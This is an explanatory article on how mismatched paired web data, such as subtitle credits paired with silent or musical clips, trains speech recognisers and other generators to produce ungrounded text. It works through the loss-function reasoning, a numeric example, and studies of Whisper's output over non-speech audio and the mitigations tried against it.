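# How noisy paired web data teaches models to produce outputs their inputs do not support

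## What is a mismatched pair, and how does it get into training data?

Speech recognisers, image captioners, translation systems and summarisers learn from paired data, in which each training example joins an input (a stretch of audio, an image or a document) to the text the model should produce from it. The largest collections come from the web, where usually nobody has checked the pairs, and in many of them the text does not fit the input.

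Subtitle credits at the end of online videos are a simple example of a mismatched pair. People who write subtitles often put their own notice on the last lines of the file, when the video is usually showing its credits over music, applause or silence. In *The Sound of Silence* (2025), the sociologist Healy reproduces an online comment that describes this habit. A program that cuts such a video into training examples will pair a few seconds of music with a line like "Subtitles by the Amara.org community". The correct transcript of the clip is empty because nobody speaks those words, but the model is trained to produce them. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes removing "subtitled by" lines from YouTube transcripts for this reason, after Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, produced such credits over silence.

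### Grounded text, additions and contradictions

The reference text in a pair is the text that the model is trained to reproduce. An output is grounded if a reader could derive every claim in it from the input, and ungrounded otherwise. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) classifies an output as unfaithful if even one span of words in it lacks support in the input. In a mismatched pair, the input does not support some or all of the reference text. If the text is about the input but adds details that the input does not contain, the pair is a partial mismatch.

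"Hallucination" is the usual name for fluent output that the input does not support, but researchers define it differently. According to Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, the term applies in most translation work only to output with no connection to the source sentence, while in summarisation it also applies to output with a single unsupported detail.

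Their survey also distinguishes contradicting an input from adding to it. If an article reports that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that gives the year as 2021 contradicts it. This is known in surveys as an intrinsic hallucination. The same article mentions that trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun, without naming a country. A summary stating that China has started such trials adds something the article neither supports nor refutes, which is an extrinsic hallucination. Additions can be true. Li and colleagues cite work on summarisation in which more than half of the invented names and other entities were factually correct. A subtitler's credit is also usually true, since the person named did write the subtitles, but it is ungrounded because nothing in the music indicates who wrote them.

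### How a model writes, and how researchers score the result

These models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the input x and the tokens it has already written. The probability of a whole text y is the product of these steps, or in logarithms

log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x).

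Training raises the probability of each reference text given its input, without checking whether the input supports the text. It therefore teaches the model to produce a credit line for music in the same way that it teaches the model to produce a transcript for speech. Under greedy decoding, the model writes the most probable next token at each step until it produces an end-of-text marker.

The standard measure for speech is the word error rate (WER), which *Lost in Transcription* (2026) defines as the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. It can exceed 100%. If a speaker says "good night" and the recogniser writes "good night thanks for watching", the three added words divided by the two correct ones give a WER of 150%. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues,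 2025) reports a WER of 104.8% for Whisper on short speech clips padded with noises. When the audio contains only silence, music or noise, the correct transcript has no words to divide by, so researchers count how often the recogniser writes anything.

Researchers evaluate translation and captioning systems with overlap scores. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with human translations. CIDEr does the same for image captions but gives rarer sequences more weight. Neither score uses the source text or image, so a system may lose very few points for fluent text that the source does not support.

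An alignment score measures how well the text of a pair fits its input, and is unrelated to aligning AI with human values. For images, the usual score is CLIP similarity. The CLIP model turns the image and the text into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher when the vectors point in more similar directions. For speech, a recogniser can compute a confidence score for how well a given text fits the audio.

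### Why scrapers accept such pairs

Good reference texts, such as video captions, are expensive to write by hand. Before *HowTo100M* (Miech, Zhukov and colleagues, 2019), video datasets with hand-written captions held tens to hundreds of thousands of clips. HowTo100M holds 136 million clips, cut from 1.22 million instructional YouTube videos, and uses the videos' existing subtitles as captions. Each subtitle line is paired with the video shown while it was on screen, which makes clips four seconds long on average.

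Collectors of translations use similar rules. CCAligned, a set of web translations, pairs pages whose addresses differ only in a language code, then matches their sentences by comparing vectors from a multilingual model. WikiMatrix pairs Wikipedia sentences in two languages when their vectors are close, although the articles are often independent accounts of the same subject rather than translations.

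All these rules rely on easily checked signs that a text and an input belong together, such as the same seconds, the same address or similar vectors. Checking whether the content matches would mean watching the clip or reading both sentences, which is much of the labour that scraping was supposed to save. Ji and colleagues call the resulting mismatch source-reference divergence and treat it as the main way data causes hallucination.

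Training on these rough pairs can still work well. Miech and colleagues' model, trained on them alone, beat earlier models trained on small hand-labelled sets at finding the right clip or step in instructional videos. But that model only matches text with video and doesn't generate text, so it can't repeat bad sentences from its training data.

### Kinds of mismatch

Some reference texts have no connection with their input. Presenters in HowTo100M ask viewers to subscribe, or chat about things the video does not show. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell et al., 2021) reports pairs in CCAligned and similar collections that share little beyond a topic. In one, the English "A map of the arrondissements of Paris" is paired with a Kikongo sentence meaning that Paris is the capital of France.

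Other texts match the recording but are mistimed. A cook may explain a step before or after doing it. A film's subtitles may run early or late throughout because they were made for a different copy of the film. *REFRAMED* (2026), a project on describing films for blind audiences, accepts a downloaded subtitle file only if at least 90% of the matched words fall within one second of a machine transcript. If a file fails, the project moves every line by one constant offset and tries again. Small shifts also do harm, because when a clip starts late, its text includes words spoken in the previous clip. *English to Central Kurdish Speech Translation* (2026) lists such shifted boundaries alongside plainly wrong transcripts and audio that is not in English. Its filter removed about 4,000 samples whose text differed too much from a machine transcript.

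Long recordings can have the reverse fault, where the text lacks words that the audio contains. *On the Effects of Heterogeneous Data Sources on Speech-to-Text Foundation Models* (2024) describes training examples that splice transcribed clips together and leave untranscribed speech in the middle. A model trained on these examples learns to skip speech rather than invent text.

Partial mismatches are harder to spot because most of the text is right. Alt text, which websites attach to images for people who cannot see them, may name a place or a photographer that the picture does not show. One pair in Kreutzer and colleagues' audit matches the English "Ask a question" with a Turkish line that contains the same words followed by a stray menu item. Other pairs have the same structure but state different facts. For example, an English sentence calls Boris Johnson the prime minister of the UK,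 while its Dutch "translation" calls Mark Rutte the prime minister of the Netherlands. The auditors warned that pairs like this may encourage a translation model to invent facts.

Wrong-language pairs come from bad labels. For example, JW300, a set of translations crawled from a religious website, has a section labelled as English and Zambian Sign Language in which both sides are English.

Boilerplate, such as subtitle credits and channel sign-offs, differs from the other kinds because the same words recur across many unrelated inputs. *Granary* (Koluguri, Sekoyan et al., 2025) compiles lists of phrases that Whisper often hallucinates, and its French example is a broadcaster's credit, "Sous-titrage Société Radio-Canada".

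Finally, machines write much of the text online. *OLMoASR* (2025) notes that many public transcripts come from speech recognisers. Text that one model writes and another trains on is called a pseudo-label. A pseudo-label may be accurate, but it may also pass the first model's errors on to the second when that model has invented content, which is why Koluguri and colleagues discard pseudo-labels that contain phrases on their lists.

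### How common mismatched pairs are

In the broadest human audit, by Kreutzer and colleagues, 51 volunteers read samples of up to 100 lines from each of 205 single-language or paired-language collections and gave every line a code. The paired collections came from CCAligned, WikiMatrix and ParaCrawl. ParaCrawl is a crawl of selected websites with an extra filter for noisy pairs. "Not language" in the table covers junk such as product codes and broken characters. The first four columns of figures weight all languages equally, and the last weights them by their size in the dataset.

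| Dataset | Languages read | Correct | Wrong translation | Wrong language | Not language | Correct, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 29% | 9% | 31% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 19% | 3% | 1% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 68% | 6% | 2% | 51% |

The sample leans towards the smallest languages, where quality was worst, so the weighted column is the better guide to an average sentence pair. About half of WikiMatrix still fails in that column. The volunteers were told to forgive translation errors if the overall meaning, or large parts of it, came through, and they counted correctly translated boilerplate as correct. Both choices make the data look better than a strict test of grounding would. However, some volunteers did not know the languages they were judging. When the team compared them with proficient readers on part of CCAligned, the two groups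 agreed on whether a pair was correct 79% of the time.

Languages with cleaner data also tended to get better translations from a model trained on these and similar collections. Across 21 languages, the share of correct pairs had a rank correlation of 0.44 with translation quality, measured by a variant of BLEU. The correlation was 0.66 for the amount of data and 0.73 for the product of the two, which is roughly the number of correct pairs.

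For video, the measured rate of mismatch depends heavily on what counts as a match. Miech and colleagues looked at 400 random clips from HowTo100M and found that 51% showed at least one object or action from the caption. By this test, a visible spoon is enough if the caption mentions one, even if nothing else in the caption is on screen. *End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos* (2019) restated the result as around 50% of pairs being misaligned, which wrongly implies that the other half is aligned. Han, Xie and Zisserman (2022), in *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video*, went through ten hours of the same dataset, 80 videos on food and entertainment, and marked whether each sentence of narration matched anything on screen. Only 30% of sentences did, and only 15% did so at the moment the presenter spoke them. Most of these sentences are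 tolerable transcripts of the soundtrack, so the same sentence can be a good reference text for the audio and a bad one for the picture.

The speech figures come mostly from automatic filters, and a filter's discard rate measures how much data it removed, not how many pairs were bad. In *OWSM v4*, Peng, Shakeel and colleagues (2025) filtered YODAS, a large public collection of YouTube audio with subtitles, starting with 370,000 hours. Realigning the text and audio and dropping stretches without speech left 345,000 hours, though part of that loss came from languages that their alignment tool did not cover. They then kept only data whose language label matched the language that software identified in both the audio and the text, which left 284,000 hours. The last filter ranked short utterances by alignment score and discarded any 30-second example that contained even one from the lowest 10%.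 This removed 41% of the remaining hours, leaving 166,000. A 30% threshold would have left 43,000.

The results without that last filter are better evidence of serious mismatch. A model fine-tuned on the 284,000 hours got stuck repeating a few tokens, and its word error rate passed 100% in nine of the eleven languages of Common Voice, a test set of short recordings. With the filter, the rates ranged from 16% to 55% across all eleven languages.

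Koluguri and colleagues kept 53% of the YODAS hours they processed, but only about 20% of the Bulgarian and Ukrainian hours, where wrong language labels were common. But they had replaced the subtitles with Whisper's transcripts before most of the filtering, so the share they kept reflects Whisper's errors as well as problems in the audio.

Professional sources have fewer mismatched pairs, but they still contain some. *EuroSpeech* (2025) aligned parliamentary recordings with official transcripts and compared the transcripts letter by letter with a speech recogniser's output. The two differed by less than 10% in 61% of the Croatian hours, 49% of the Danish and 42% of the Norwegian. Some of the difference comes from the recogniser's own errors. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) rejected 17.8% of its Swiss television segments, nearly half of them because they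 were mostly silent. It rejected 2,362 segments, about 0.7% of the total, for credits, music cues and similar text. That may be an undercount, since each rejected segment is listed under only one reason and a credit shown during silence could have been counted as silence.

The mix of YouTube subtitles has since changed. For *YODAS v3*, Chen, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) gathered another 1.1 million hours and used human-uploaded subtitles wherever a video had them. These made up only 3.7% of the data, down from 20% in the previous version, and the rest were automatic captions. Training without any score-based filter now gave the best results in six of seven languages, and in the seventh, English, it was only 0.6 percentage points worse. Chen and colleagues suspect that automatic captions have improved. The comparison with the older data is loose, because they started from a model that Peng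 and colleagues had already trained on cleaned YODAS, and they kept the language checks. They also tested on Common Voice again, in which people read sentences aloud, so the good scores don't show what a model trained on unfiltered captions writes when it hears music.

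## Why does training on mismatched pairs produce fluent inventions?

Training raises the probability of every reference text, supported or not, by minimising the average, over all training pairs, of

−log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the model's probability for the reference text y given the input x. Researchers call this average the log loss, or cross-entropy. A pair adds nothing to it if the model gives the reference text a probability of 1, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

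### The lowest loss goes to a copy of the data

Suppose the same clip appears four times in the training data, three times with transcript A and once with transcript B. A model that gives A a probability of 75% and B 25% has an average loss of 0.56, using natural logarithms. A model that gives A 99% and B 1% has an average loss of 1.16, because its loss on the single B pair is 4.6. Any split other than 75 to 25 gives a higher average loss than 0.56, whichever transcript is correct.

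*Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) explains that the log loss equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model, plus a constant that the model cannot change. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. A model therefore reaches the lowest possible loss only when it gives every text, including faulty ones, a probability equal to that text's share of the data for the same input.

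KL divergence is also asymmetric. It heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to a text that is in the data, but it penalizes probability on other texts only indirectly, because that leaves less for the texts in the data. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, discusses hallucination in connection with this asymmetry. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, list "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of false statements, but consider it too obvious to need a formal treatment.

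Trained models can come close to this optimum. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found an English sentence, "(The President cut off the speaker)", that appears almost 800 times in a training set with 36 different French translations. Their model gave those translations probabilities that closely matched their frequencies.

### A mixture of grounded and mismatched text

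For inputs of a given kind, the texts in the data form a mixture:

p(y | x) = (1 − ε(x)) · g(y | x) + ε(x) · n(y | x)

On the left, p(y | x) is how often the text y accompanies inputs like x in the data, and therefore the probability that an optimally trained model assigns to y. The symbol ε(x) is the share of those inputs whose text is mismatched, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

g(y | x) covers the grounded texts. For clear speech it puts nearly all its probability on one transcript, for a photograph it spreads it over many acceptable captions, and for music without singing it puts all of it on the empty transcript. n(y | x) covers the mismatched texts, such as subtitle credits, sentences from a neighbouring clip or headlines with an added date. A text belongs to n even if only one word in it lacks support.

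Kang and Hashimoto split the data similarly, but with one fixed share for the whole dataset. Letting ε vary with x matters because mismatches cluster. Suppose a collection has 100,000 clips, of which 1,000 contain only music. If 400 of the music clips have mismatched text and all other pairs are fine, only 0.4% of the collection is mismatched, but ε(x) is 40% for music. A model trained on this collection could transcribe speech almost perfectly and still invent text over music very often.

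"Inputs like x" are inputs that the model cannot distinguish from x in any way that helps it predict the text. In web data, the input rarely contains a sign that its paired text is mismatched. If it did, the model could learn to produce mismatched texts only when that sign was present, which is the idea behind control tokens.

### When the input carries little information

When the input doesn't help a model choose between texts, the best it can do is reproduce how often each text accompanies inputs of that kind. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, gives the example of writing a biography from a table of facts. A model that sees only the text so far assigns roughly equal probability to every birth month. If the table lists the birth month, a model that also sees the table puts its probability on that month. Otherwise, it has no more information about the month than the first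 model.

The result is fluent because people wrote most of the mismatched texts, and because the model writes one token at a time. After it writes "thanks for", "watching" is a likely next word whatever the audio contains. Ott and colleagues measured this with another kind of noise, pairs in which the "translation" is a copy of the source sentence. Their model gave the first copied word a low probability that matched the rate of such copies in the data, but after three copied words it was almost certain to continue copying. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) say in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* that Whisper can similarly give fluent word sequences a high probability even with little or no evidence of speech.

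When an input is uninformative, the model falls back on the text paired with uninformative inputs in training, which may differ from the text in the dataset as a whole. In the clearest test of this, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions (*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*). In one version of the data, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the answers to questions on unfamiliar subjects were split evenly between B and C. Both models mostly answered familiar test questions correctly. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's towards half B and half C.

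They also tried open questions, labelling the unfamiliar ones "I don't know". The model then gave that reply more often the less familiar the question was. When the same number of "I don't know" labels was not tied to unfamiliar questions, the model's replies no longer varied with familiarity. These models had to recall facts rather than read them from an input, so the experiment is only an analogy for a recogniser given music. But it suggests that the labels on hard training examples determine what a model writes when it lacks the information to answer.

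### When texts add details that the input lacks

In many partial mismatches, the type of detail added is predictable, but its value is not. Kang and Hashimoto classified 300 headlines from Gigaword, a collection of news text paired with headlines, and found that 35% stated facts missing from the text. One article about a new Microsoft system had the headline "Microsoft Makes Long-Awaited Software Upgrade Available to Businesses Thursday", though the text given to the model did not include a day.

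Suppose such headlines always name a weekday, all five weekdays are equally common, and the articles give no clue which is right. The model then minimizes its loss by giving each day a probability of 20%. Greedy decoding picks one of them and is wrong four times out of five. Leaving the day out would be safer, but the model learns to do that only as often as the headlines do, which in this example is never. The loss on these headlines also stays high, because training cannot make the day predictable. In Kang and Hashimoto's sample, the average loss was 34.3 for headlines with new facts and 20.5 for the rest.

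*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem in early versions of OpenAI's Whisper, which wrote plausible but almost always wrong names for the people speaking. Many training transcripts name the speaker, but 30 seconds of audio rarely reveal who it is, so the model learned to guess. Briefly fine-tuning it on transcripts without speaker names stopped this.

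### Repeated and unique noise

Models trained on two datasets with the same ε(x) can produce very different output, depending on how varied the mismatched texts are. If the mismatched texts are all the same string, that string has probability ε(x), whereas 1,000 equally common strings would each have probability ε(x)/1,000.

Sampling, the main alternative to greedy decoding, draws each token at random according to its probability. A model at the optimum therefore produces a mismatched text in a share ε(x) of samples, whether the noise is repeated or unique. Greedy decoding tends to produce a repeated string every time once the string is common enough, and to ignore thinly spread noise. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this contrast by adding both kinds of noise to translation data.

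However, greedy decoding picks the most likely next token, not the most likely whole text. If many stray lines begin with the same word, their probabilities add up at the first step, so the model may start writing even though no single line is common.

Ott and colleagues showed the difference between the two ways of decoding in an experiment. They replaced each of ten words throughout a training set with one of two substitutes, in fixed proportions. When they sampled from the trained model, the substitutes appeared in nearly the same proportions. Beam search, which works like greedy decoding but keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step, used the more common substitute far too often.

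Noise can also determine a model's output when it makes up only a minority of the training data, because a sentence may have hundreds of correct translations that share the probability between them, while copying the source gives only one string. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training pairs in Ott and colleagues' two datasets were copies. Their English-French model copied the source in 2.6% of cases under greedy decoding and in 3.5% when beam search kept 20 candidates. A wider search copies more often because it is more likely to keep the improbable first word of a copy, after which the rest of the copy is nearly certain.

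Whisper's output over non-speech audio looks more like repeated noise. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran Whisper large-v3 on 4,421 clips without a voice, and 53.6% of the outputs exactly matched entries in a list of known hallucinations. Much of that list came from Whisper's own earlier output, so the matches show that the phrases recur but not where they came from.

### A worked example with invented numbers

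Suppose a training set has 1,000 clips of music from the closing credits of videos. The transcript is empty for 600 of them and "thanks for watching" for 250. The other 150 have stray lines that are all different and rarely share a first word. The clips sound alike, so the model cannot tell from the music which text goes with which clip. If it minimizes its training loss, it assigns a probability of 60% to the empty transcript, 25% to the phrase and 15% to the stray lines combined. Greedy decoding then picks the end-of-text marker as the first token, so the model outputs nothing.

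Now suppose the developers keep only one empty clip in ten, since silence and music are plentiful and teach little about speech. That leaves 460 clips, of which 60 are empty. The phrase now accounts for 250 of the 460, or 54%, so greedy decoding writes it for every such clip. ε(x) has risen from 40% to 87%, even though nobody has added a bad pair.

Next, the developers notice the phrase and remove 90% of the clips that contain it. Greedy decoding outputs nothing again, because the 60 empty clips now outnumber the 25 with the phrase and no single stray line is common. But under sampling, the model still invents text in 175 of 235 cases, or 74%.

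| Training clips | Empty | "Thanks for watching" | Stray lines | Greedy decoding | Sampling invents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 250 (25%) | 150 (15%) | Nothing | 40% |
| One empty clip in ten kept | 60 (13%) | 250 (54%) | 150 (33%) | "Thanks for watching" | 87% |
| 90% of the phrase also removed | 60 (26%) | 25 (11%) | 150 (64%) | Nothing | 74% |

In practice, developers do reduce the amount of silence in training data. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on only a sample of the segments without speech. They also taught it a special marker for such segments, whereas in the example an empty transcript is the only way to indicate that nobody is speaking. Other datasets contain almost no empty clips. Zolkepli points out that collections of pseudo-labels usually start from recordings already cut to speech, and that filters then discard the transcripts the first model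 wrote for the few clips without a voice.

### Why a low loss or a good score can hide the fault

Developers usually check a model on pairs held out from the same source, which contain the same noise. In the 460-clip version of the example, more than half of the held-out music clips would also have "thanks for watching" as their reference text. A model that correctly assigned 99% probability to the empty transcript would have a loss of at least 4.6 on each of those clips, so the model that invents the phrase would have the lower loss.

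A low average loss can hide many bad outputs. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes an image model that draws 99% of its samples from pure noise and 1% from an excellent model. Its loss is at most log 100, or 4.61, higher per image than the excellent model's, while the losses of different image models can differ by thousands. The argument fits long texts better than short ones, because 4.61 is a large difference for a three-word transcript. But if music makes up 1% of the test clips, even an extra 4.61 on every music clip raises the average loss by less than 0.05.

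Losses on different datasets are not comparable either. Zolkepli fine-tuned Whisper 66 times, in 33 pairs. In each pair, only one model's training data included 22,845 clips of synthetic voices speaking phrases that Whisper tends to hallucinate. With the spoken phrases, 47% of the training texts were empty; without them, 77% were. Empty text is easy to predict, so the models trained without the spoken phrases had a much lower median loss at the end of training, 0.322 against 0.621 (excluding the six runs that retrained the whole network). But in 31 of the 33 pairs, the model trained without them produced words for more of the test clips that contained no voice.

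Benchmarks with noisy reference texts can reward invention. Filippova worked with WikiBio, which pairs tables of facts from Wikipedia with the first sentence of the biography. An earlier study had found that 62% of those sentences contain information missing from the table. An ordinary model trained on these pairs had a BLEU score, which measures overlap with the reference sentences, of 41.0, and human raters judged 51% of its sentences faithful to the table. A version trained to invent less had a BLEU score of 36.5, but 76% of its sentences were faithful. Some of the ordinary model's advantage in BLEU probably came from matching details that were missing from the tables.

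Clean reference texts do not help if the test leaves out the inputs where ε(x) is high. Standard speech tests, for example, consist of recorded speech. Whisper large-v3 has a word error rate of 3.5% on LibriSpeech, a test set of read audiobooks, but Zolkepli found that it wrote words for 89.9% of 1,168 clips of non-speech sounds. The choice of recordings matters even when they come from similar sources. A search for obvious hallucinations flagged 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, which is uncut YouTube audio, and 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which keeps only the speech from podcasts and YouTube videos.

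Most tests of factual knowledge also encourage guessing. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues show that, under such rules, a model gets the best expected score by always guessing.

### Why more of the same data does not cure it

In the formula, ε(x) is a share, so more data from the same source would not change it. Ten times as many credits clips would bring 6,000 empty transcripts, 2,500 copies of the phrase and 1,500 stray lines, and the best model would give them the same probabilities as before.

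More data brings a model closer to that optimum. Theis and colleagues note that a model reaches the true distribution of its data only if it has unlimited examples and can represent that distribution. Ott and colleagues compared models trained on a small translation dataset and on one about 100 times larger. Both models underused very rare words, by nearly 1.5 percentage points with the small dataset and 0.4 with the large one. A closer fit is an improvement only where the texts are good, because the model also reproduces the noise in bad texts more accurately.

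*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that enough suitable training data can make hallucination arbitrarily rare. This is consistent with the point above, because the result requires data with a particular property, which a larger scrape with the same faults would still lack.

Developers can reduce these inventions by changing ε(x) itself. They can add correctly labelled clips of music, remove bad pairs or give the model more of the input. If a recogniser received a whole interview instead of 30 seconds, the audio would often include the speaker's name, and a transcript containing the name would then be grounded.

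### What the formula leaves out

The mixture formula describes a model that has reached the optimum, on inputs like those it trained on. It holds regardless of how the network works inside. Real models differ from this ideal in several ways, and some of their inventions have other causes.

Models can invent facts even if every training text is correct. Kalai and colleagues prove this for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after training on them. The proof assumes that the model is well calibrated (its probabilities match actual frequencies), which training on log loss encourages. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had reached a similar conclusion in a simpler setting. The result concerns facts that a model has to remember, so it applies less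 to a transcriber or translator, whose input should contain what it needs.

Memorisation is another cause. Raunak and colleagues trained ten translation models on different parts of a dataset of 160,000 pairs, and looked for pairs that a model translated well only if it had trained on them. They then added a common word to the start of each source sentence. The new translation had almost nothing in common with the original one for 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences, compared with one of 100 random sentences. Memorisation of single pairs is less likely to explain Whisper's inventions, because Radford and colleagues trained the original models for only two to three passes over 680,000 hours of audio. The models could still learn a phrase that recurs in thousands of different clips without many passes.

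Networks also produce text that resembles their training data but does not appear in it. When Ott and colleagues planted small amounts of copied text, sampling produced too few exact copies, but it also produced partial copies, which were not in the training data. The combined rate of exact and partial copies matched the planted rate. A model trained on stray lines may likewise write new ones that combine pieces of several, so noise could still be the source of an invented sentence that is not in the training data.

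Limited training matters too. Zolkepli fine-tuned models with and without the spoken phrases, and in both cases every voice-free training clip was paired with an empty text. By the formula, both sets of models should have learned to output no text for such clips. After 1,000 training steps, most still produced words for more than half of the voice-free test clips. The spoken phrases did help, but for reasons the formula does not cover.

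Finally, the formula does not cover inputs unlike anything in the training data, for which the output depends on the network. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested models on eight datasets with increasingly unfamiliar images and text. The predictions drifted towards the best single answer a model could give without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the overall frequency of each label. In the networks they examined, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the fixed parts of the network increasingly determined the output. This pattern did not hold for some inputs, including images deliberately altered to fool the model. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), networks that predict an unbounded number from a few inputs tend to give ever more extreme values instead. Text generators cannot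 diverge in that way because they choose from a fixed vocabulary with probabilities that sum to 1. The models tested on the eight datasets predicted labels and numbers rather than written text, but a recogniser that drifted towards its most common transcripts would still write fluent sentences.

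## Why do speech recognisers write "thanks for watching" over silence?

Speech recognisers most likely learned "thanks for watching" from online videos that end with music or silence. Whisper is the best-documented case. OpenAI described in 2022 how it collected Whisper's training data but has never published the data, so outside researchers have had to infer its contents from the model's output.

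### How OpenAI built the training data

Radford and colleagues gathered 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts online. Of these, 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and 125,000 hours paired non-English speech with English text. They cut the recordings into 30-second segments and paired each one with the part of the transcript that fell within it.

Many of the raw transcripts were poor, so the team wrote automatic filters. One removed text that looked like the output of other speech recognisers, which often has no commas or is entirely in capitals. Another dropped pairs whose speech and transcript were in different languages, unless the transcript was in English, in which case the pair became translation data. A third removed near-duplicate transcripts. The team then trained a first model, calculated its error rate on each source of data, and inspected the large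 sources with high error rates by hand. Many transcripts in these sources were incomplete or out of step with the audio, and the team removed the low-quality sources it found.

Many errors still got through. The finished dataset supposedly had 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, more than it had for French, Spanish or Russian. Most of those hours were actually English speech with English captions, and the language detector had misclassified the speech as Welsh.

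These filters did not check whether anyone spoke the words in a given segment. A subtitle credit has normal punctuation because a person wrote it, and it is usually in the same language as the other subtitles. Removing near-duplicates would probably miss it too, since the rest of each transcript is different. One false line at the end of a good transcript also hardly changes the error rate of a whole source.

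Radford and colleagues kept some segments without speech and trained the model to write a no-speech token for them, in the position where it would otherwise name the language. They do not explain how they identified these segments. If they looked for 30-second segments with no text in the transcript, then music transcribed with only a credit would have counted as speech, and the model would have learned to write the credit.

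The probability of the no-speech token did not reliably identify silence on its own. Whisper therefore treats a segment as silent only if that probability is above 60% and the average log-probability of the words it would write is below −1 (a typical token probability of about 37%). The second condition protects real speech, but it also lets through any stock phrase to which the model assigns a high probability.

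### The guessed speaker names

Radford and colleagues traced early Whisper models' tendency to guess speakers' names to training transcripts that contained names, and brief fine-tuning on transcripts without them ended the guessing. No outside study of Whisper can match this evidence, because the developers could read the training transcripts and change them. However, they did not report how often Whisper guessed names before and after the fine-tuning, or a comparison with equally brief fine-tuning on ordinary transcripts. The fix also dealt only with names, and their 2022 paper still lists "complete hallucination", a transcript unrelated to the audio, among Whisper's remaining faults.

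### What Whisper writes when nobody is speaking

Barański and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings that contained no speech, and it produced text for 40.3% of them. Two phrases made up about 35% of these outputs, but according to Zolkepli, the team's published tally has 30,407 different entries.

The study was strict in counting any text at all as an invention. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala note in their summary of the study that the inventions included applause markers and imitations of animal noises. When a recogniser writes "applause" over the sound of clapping, the audio supports the word, even though the word is not a transcript of speech.

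The rate also varied with clip length. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala take this as a sign that part of the problem lies in the model generating text one token at a time. Another possibility is that clip length changes the input. Whisper pads shorter clips to 30 seconds, so a one-second bark reaches the model followed by 29 seconds of digital silence.

Other tests of the same model give very different rates, so the 40.3% is best read as the result for one set of recordings and settings. Zolkepli found words in 61.9% of outputs for 42 clips of quiet room noise and in 97.0% for 600 clips of music. If a lone full stop counts as text, both figures are 100%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, who counted only the text left after Whisper's no-speech filter, report 44.25% for one set of everyday sounds and 76.08% for a set of city noises. Zolkepli points out that some of the software companies use to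 run Whisper has no setting for that filter. Those companies' users may therefore see more invented text than published tests suggest.

### Blocking phrases and detecting speech

Barański and colleagues then made a blocklist of 294 phrases that Whisper often invents, which they called the Bag of Hallucinations. Deleting these phrases from Whisper's transcripts lowered its word error rate on speech with added noise.

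Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala had much less success with their own blocklist. It cut the share of everyday sounds with invented text from 44.25% to 38.75%, and the share of city noises only from 76.08% to 75.41%. They had collected their phrases from just 1,200 clips, so this is a harsher test than the original list would face. But any blocklist will miss the many invented phrases that each occur only rarely.

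A blocklist may also delete things people really said. Zolkepli compared Whisper's output with a much longer list of known hallucinations. In recordings that did contain speech, about a fifth of the outputs exactly matched an entry. He concludes that a blocklist is useful only after another check has established that the audio is blank.

A voice activity detector, a separate program, finds the stretches with speech and passes only those to the recogniser. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested WhisperX, which adds a detector to Whisper. Across three collections of sounds, the average share with invented text fell from 47% to 5%. The word error rate on LibriSpeech's read audiobooks also fell, from 4.06% to 2.67% on the easier test set and from 5.87% to 4.74% on the harder one. Audiobook readers speak clearly, though, so these results don't show how often a detector would cut out someone with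 a weak or halting voice. Whisper's built-in check has a smaller effect, lowering the average word error rate from 10.6% to 10.2% in Radford and colleagues' tests on long recordings.

Both methods leave the model as it was, whereas the developers of some newer recognisers train them to write nothing when nobody speaks.

### Inventions in recordings of real speech

Conversation with pauses is a more realistic test than a recording of a jackhammer. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper on interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes it harder to speak. The interviews came from a research archive with restricted access, so OpenAI had probably not trained on them. The team cut them into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, ten seconds long on average.

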